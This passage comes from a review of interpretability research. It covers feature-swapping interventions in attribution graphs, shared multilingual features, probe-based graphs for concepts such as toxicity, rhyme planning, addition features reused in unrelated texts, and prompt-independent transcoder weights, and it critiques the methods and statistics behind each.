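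To replace Indiana with Minnesota, they run the prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, suppress the features grouped under Indiana and its capital, and add those grouped under Minnesota and its capital. The model then begins to write "St. Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". They let attention patterns respond to the change, which makes the test less artificial than keeping attention fixed. If a swap fails at the standard strength, they try other strengths. They also try seven combinations of the three kinds of features, which for this question represent the city, the state and the capital.

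They compared their groups with random features from the same layers and with the features that had the most influence in the graph:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

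The advantage of the labelled groups is too large to be an accident, but the percentages are flattering. Each counts a pair as a success if any combination and strength worked. When Birardi and Paulo used all three kinds of features at one fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4% for state capitals and 6.7% for books. They also counted an answer as right if one of its longer words appeared anywhere in a short continuation. On state capitals, the new answer rose, the old one fell and the two changed places at the first new token in only 34.9% of pairs, even with the best combination. (The tables also have an oddity. Random features succeed more often on states in single tries, at 4.6%, than as the best of several tries, at 0.7%. Either figure is far below 72.8%.)

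The combinations reveal which part of the mechanism carries over. These are the success rates for state capitals at the standard strength:

| Features swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

A swap that includes the new capital's features could succeed just by promoting the answer. Swapping the state features alone is more informative, because the model still has to get from the new state to its capital. This worked on about a quarter of the pairs. Swapping only the city features rarely worked, so there is little evidence here that the step from city to state works with features from another prompt. On the book questions, swapping the book features alone worked for 63.3% of pairs, compared with 5.6% when the character, book and author features were swapped together.

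Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with human-made groups for the Dallas prompt. They used each set to try to change the answer to "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human-made groups, and none when the human labels were shuffled. The human-made groups used about 4 features per swap, while the automatic ones used nearly 100.

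In an earlier version of this test, the 200 most influential features redirected 82% of the states, about as many as the labelled groups. Birardi and Paulo then realised that they had also given these features the automatic labels and tried the seven combinations with them. Using the same 200 features as one unsorted set redirected only 2%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sorting the features into city, state and capital rather than from choosing them.

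#### How similar the graphs are

Swaps can work even if two prompts share few features, so Birardi and Paulo measured the overlap separately. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap averaged 0.465 for state capitals and between 0.286 and 0.364 for the other questions. They present this as a test of rewording, but the number of comparisons for state capitals (1,225) is the number of possible pairs of 50 states, so the figures appear to describe similarity between prompts about different entities.

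The overlap was highest in the early layers and fell in the late ones, from 0.543 to 0.293 for state capitals and from 0.496 to 0.164 for products. Much of the overlap probably comes from words the prompts share, such as "capital" and "state", and would disappear in a sentence with different words.

Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair. Their graphs share 148 of 265 features, an overlap of 0.56, which is at about the 93rd percentile of state pairs. Judging from this well-known example would therefore make the Texas step seem more general than it is.

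Of the 148 shared features, 119 have the same label in both graphs and carry about half of the total influence in each. The other 29 have different labels, and 15 of those are labeled as promoting "Austin" in one graph and "Sacramento" in the other. These 15 may promote the answer to this kind of question, whichever city it is. Labels that are accurate for one prompt can therefore make a shared mechanism look like two separate ones, which is the opposite of the error that broad groups cause.

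All four kinds of question follow fixed templates in English. When the researchers tried their method on a French sentence about the opposite of "petit", it produced incoherent results until they added a list of French function words. The incoherence came from the labelling method and doesn't show that Gemma handles the French sentence differently.

### The same concepts in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts share few or no words, but they have the same meaning and their graphs have a similar structure. Multilingual features for smallness and the idea of an opposite lead to features for largeness. Other features represent the language and help select the right word for "large".

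To check that the multilingual features have the same function in each language, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a suitable synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer by replacing the features that track it.

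This is strong evidence that the features work across languages, because the inserted features came from a single English sentence and still produced the right French and Chinese words. However, the synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their activation on the English prompt, which is unnaturally strong. This level was similar for all three languages.

The swaps also don't reveal the whole mechanism. The "opposite" features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show. The multilingual features for largeness also often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones.

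One pair of opposites can't establish that Haiku generally works this way, so Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they measured how many active features a paragraph shared with its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared many more features in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, where features were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

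This covers a much wider range of text than the three prompts, but it measures only which features are active. A feature for rabbits could be active in all versions of a paragraph but affect the next word in only one.

### One concept in a hundred texts

Two graphs may also differ just because the prompts lead to different next words. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, avoid this by tracing the model's recognition of a concept instead of its next word. They train a linear classifier to detect a concept, such as toxicity, in the residual stream, and make its score the end point of the graph:

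S = θ · x

where x is the stream at one layer and position, and θ is the direction that the classifier has learned. Suppose a harassment report quotes an abusive message and the model continues with "removed". An ordinary graph explains the word "removed", but not how the model recognised the abuse. A graph that ends in S addresses the recognition.

In Gemma 2 2B, the toxicity graphs and the next-word graphs contained features with different effects. Switching off features found only in the toxicity graphs lowered the classifier's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Switching off features found only in the next-word graphs changed the next word every time but left the score almost unchanged, at 101.8. The effects were less distinct for truthfulness, and in Llama 3.2 1B the features specific to the truthfulness graphs had almost no effect on the score. Still,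 the toxicity result suggests that a model can recognise something in the same way on two prompts even if their next-word graphs differ.

Palit and colleagues then compared graphs from 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The features that best predicted the classifier's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. The rest of each graph varied a lot. They conclude that many different circuits share a core of features.

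The comparison with random features is lenient. A feature that appears on only two prompts could hardly predict scores across 100 prompts, so choosing predictive features already favours common ones. The measurement also covers features but not the connections between them, so a core of recurring features could still interact differently on each prompt.

The common features also don't always represent the concept itself. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text. Another feature appeared on 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the prompts that only required recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in the reasoning prompts, rather than to reasoning itself. Both features might be useless outside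 their datasets, even though they would seem very general within them.

### Planned words in other poems

Recurrence is especially hard to interpret when the proposed mechanism is planning. A "rabbit" feature might be active before the end of a line because the model is planning to write "rabbit", or because carrots appear earlier in the poem. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen's 2026 study of whether language models plan rhymes uses two falsifiable conditions. As Birardi and Paulo summarise them, the model must predict the planned word before writing it, and that prediction must causally affect the word it writes.

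In the "rabbit" couplet, Haiku seems to meet both conditions, since suppressing the planned word changed the ending. It is unclear whether Haiku meets even the first condition in the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words.

They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

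That is good evidence that the causal part of the mechanism works on poems the researchers hadn't selected for it. It doesn't show that Haiku would have planned a word on its own in those poems. The new line also doesn't rhyme with "fall", so the added feature evidently overrode the rhyme instead of acting through the usual search for a rhyming word.

### Addition in unexpected places

The best example of reuse in unrelated natural text concerns addition. Lindsey and colleagues took the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 from the graph for 36+59, looked at other texts on which it was active, and found that many had nothing to do with written sums:

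- In a table of astronomical observations, one period begins at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model expects this one to end at minute 45.
- In a financial table, the costs rise by a nearly constant amount from row to row, and the model has to continue the series.
- In a list of scientific references, the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

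Nobody wrote these texts to test addition, and the numbers in them are the only sign that it is needed. The graph for the journal reference contains five of the features from the graphs for simple sums. They work together with features that represent when the journal began.

The researchers then suppressed the feature for 6 + 9 on the reference, which changed the model's prediction, mostly by affecting later features. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. So the feature is active in a very different context, has a similar place in the graph, and responds to a swap as the original explanation predicts, and few other findings in this area have all three kinds of support.

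The same features can also serve a different purpose. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. But the correct answer is 27, and other features that recognise the form of the expression help the model use the 9 as an intermediate result. Checking only whether the features for 4 + 5 still promote "9" would confirm that they do, but miss how they contribute to the right answer.

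Searching for texts on which a feature is active can show that it is usually active on texts that require a particular computation, but not how often the model uses it for that computation. Suppose the feature is active on 100 texts, 90 of which involve adding 6 and 9. If another 910 texts involve the same addition without activating it, the feature is active on only 9% of the texts that involve the addition. To measure this percentage, researchers would have to collect texts that require the addition before looking at any features, which is difficult when the sums are hidden in journal references.

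### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

Transcoders offer a way to study generality without choosing more prompts. The part of a connection that stays at one token position depends only on fixed vectors, so researchers can calculate its weight once for all texts. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues define this weight as

V(i→j) = (Σ_ℓ dᵢ(ℓ)) · eⱼ

where dᵢ(ℓ) is feature i's decoder vector for layer ℓ, eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector, and the sum covers the layers in between.

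The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games.

They correct for this by taking into account how features behave on real text. The simplest correction multiplies the weight by the average activation of i, counting only tokens on which j is active:

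ERA(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ]

Here a is activation, E is an average over many tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when j is active and 0 otherwise. ERA stands for expected residual attribution. Because weak activations are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that counts tokens more heavily when j is strongly active on them. This version, which they call TWERA, is the adjusted weight described in connection with known and unknown names.

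Suppose that a "say Austin" feature has an activation of 2 on ten tokens in a sample and is off on the others. TWERA is then V multiplied by an earlier feature's average activation on those ten tokens. Three earlier features might compare as follows:

| Earlier feature | V | Activation on those ten tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.3 | 3 on eight of them, 0 on two | 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 |
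| Polish surnames | 0.9 | 0 on all ten | 0 |
| English prose | 0.05 | 20 on all ten | 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 |

The raw weights rank the Polish surnames first, although they never affect "say Austin" in practice. The correction removes them, but it also moves the feature for English prose from last place to first. Ameisen and colleagues saw this kind of effect in real features, where the correction made some extremely small weights among the most important. The corrected weights therefore depend heavily on which features are often active together. For the game-name feature, the corrected weights were much easier to interpret than the raw ones.

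The correction also brings back some of the averaging that single-prompt graphs avoid. Ameisen and colleagues liken ERA to an average of all attribution graphs over many tokens, restricted to effects within one position. A connection that matters greatly in a rare context will get a low score if the later feature is mostly active in other contexts.

Another solution is to consider only features active in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, which left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most connections between these features made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Features for adding particular digits feed into features for particular properties of the sum. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 gets input from the features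 for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

The researchers thus used fixed weights to give a general account of a mechanism they had first seen on one prompt. Addition is an unusually favourable case, because they could list every possible problem. They had a few successes outside addition, such as finding that features for harmful requests in Haiku get input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they found most prompt-independent connections hard to understand.

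The main thing these weights leave out is attention. They cover only effects at a single token position, but attention heads have to move the name "Mary" to the final "to" before the model can repeat it. Researchers could calculate another set of weights for every head, but those would apply only when the head attends from "to" to "Mary". They would need to know what makes the head attend there before they could say how general such a connection is.
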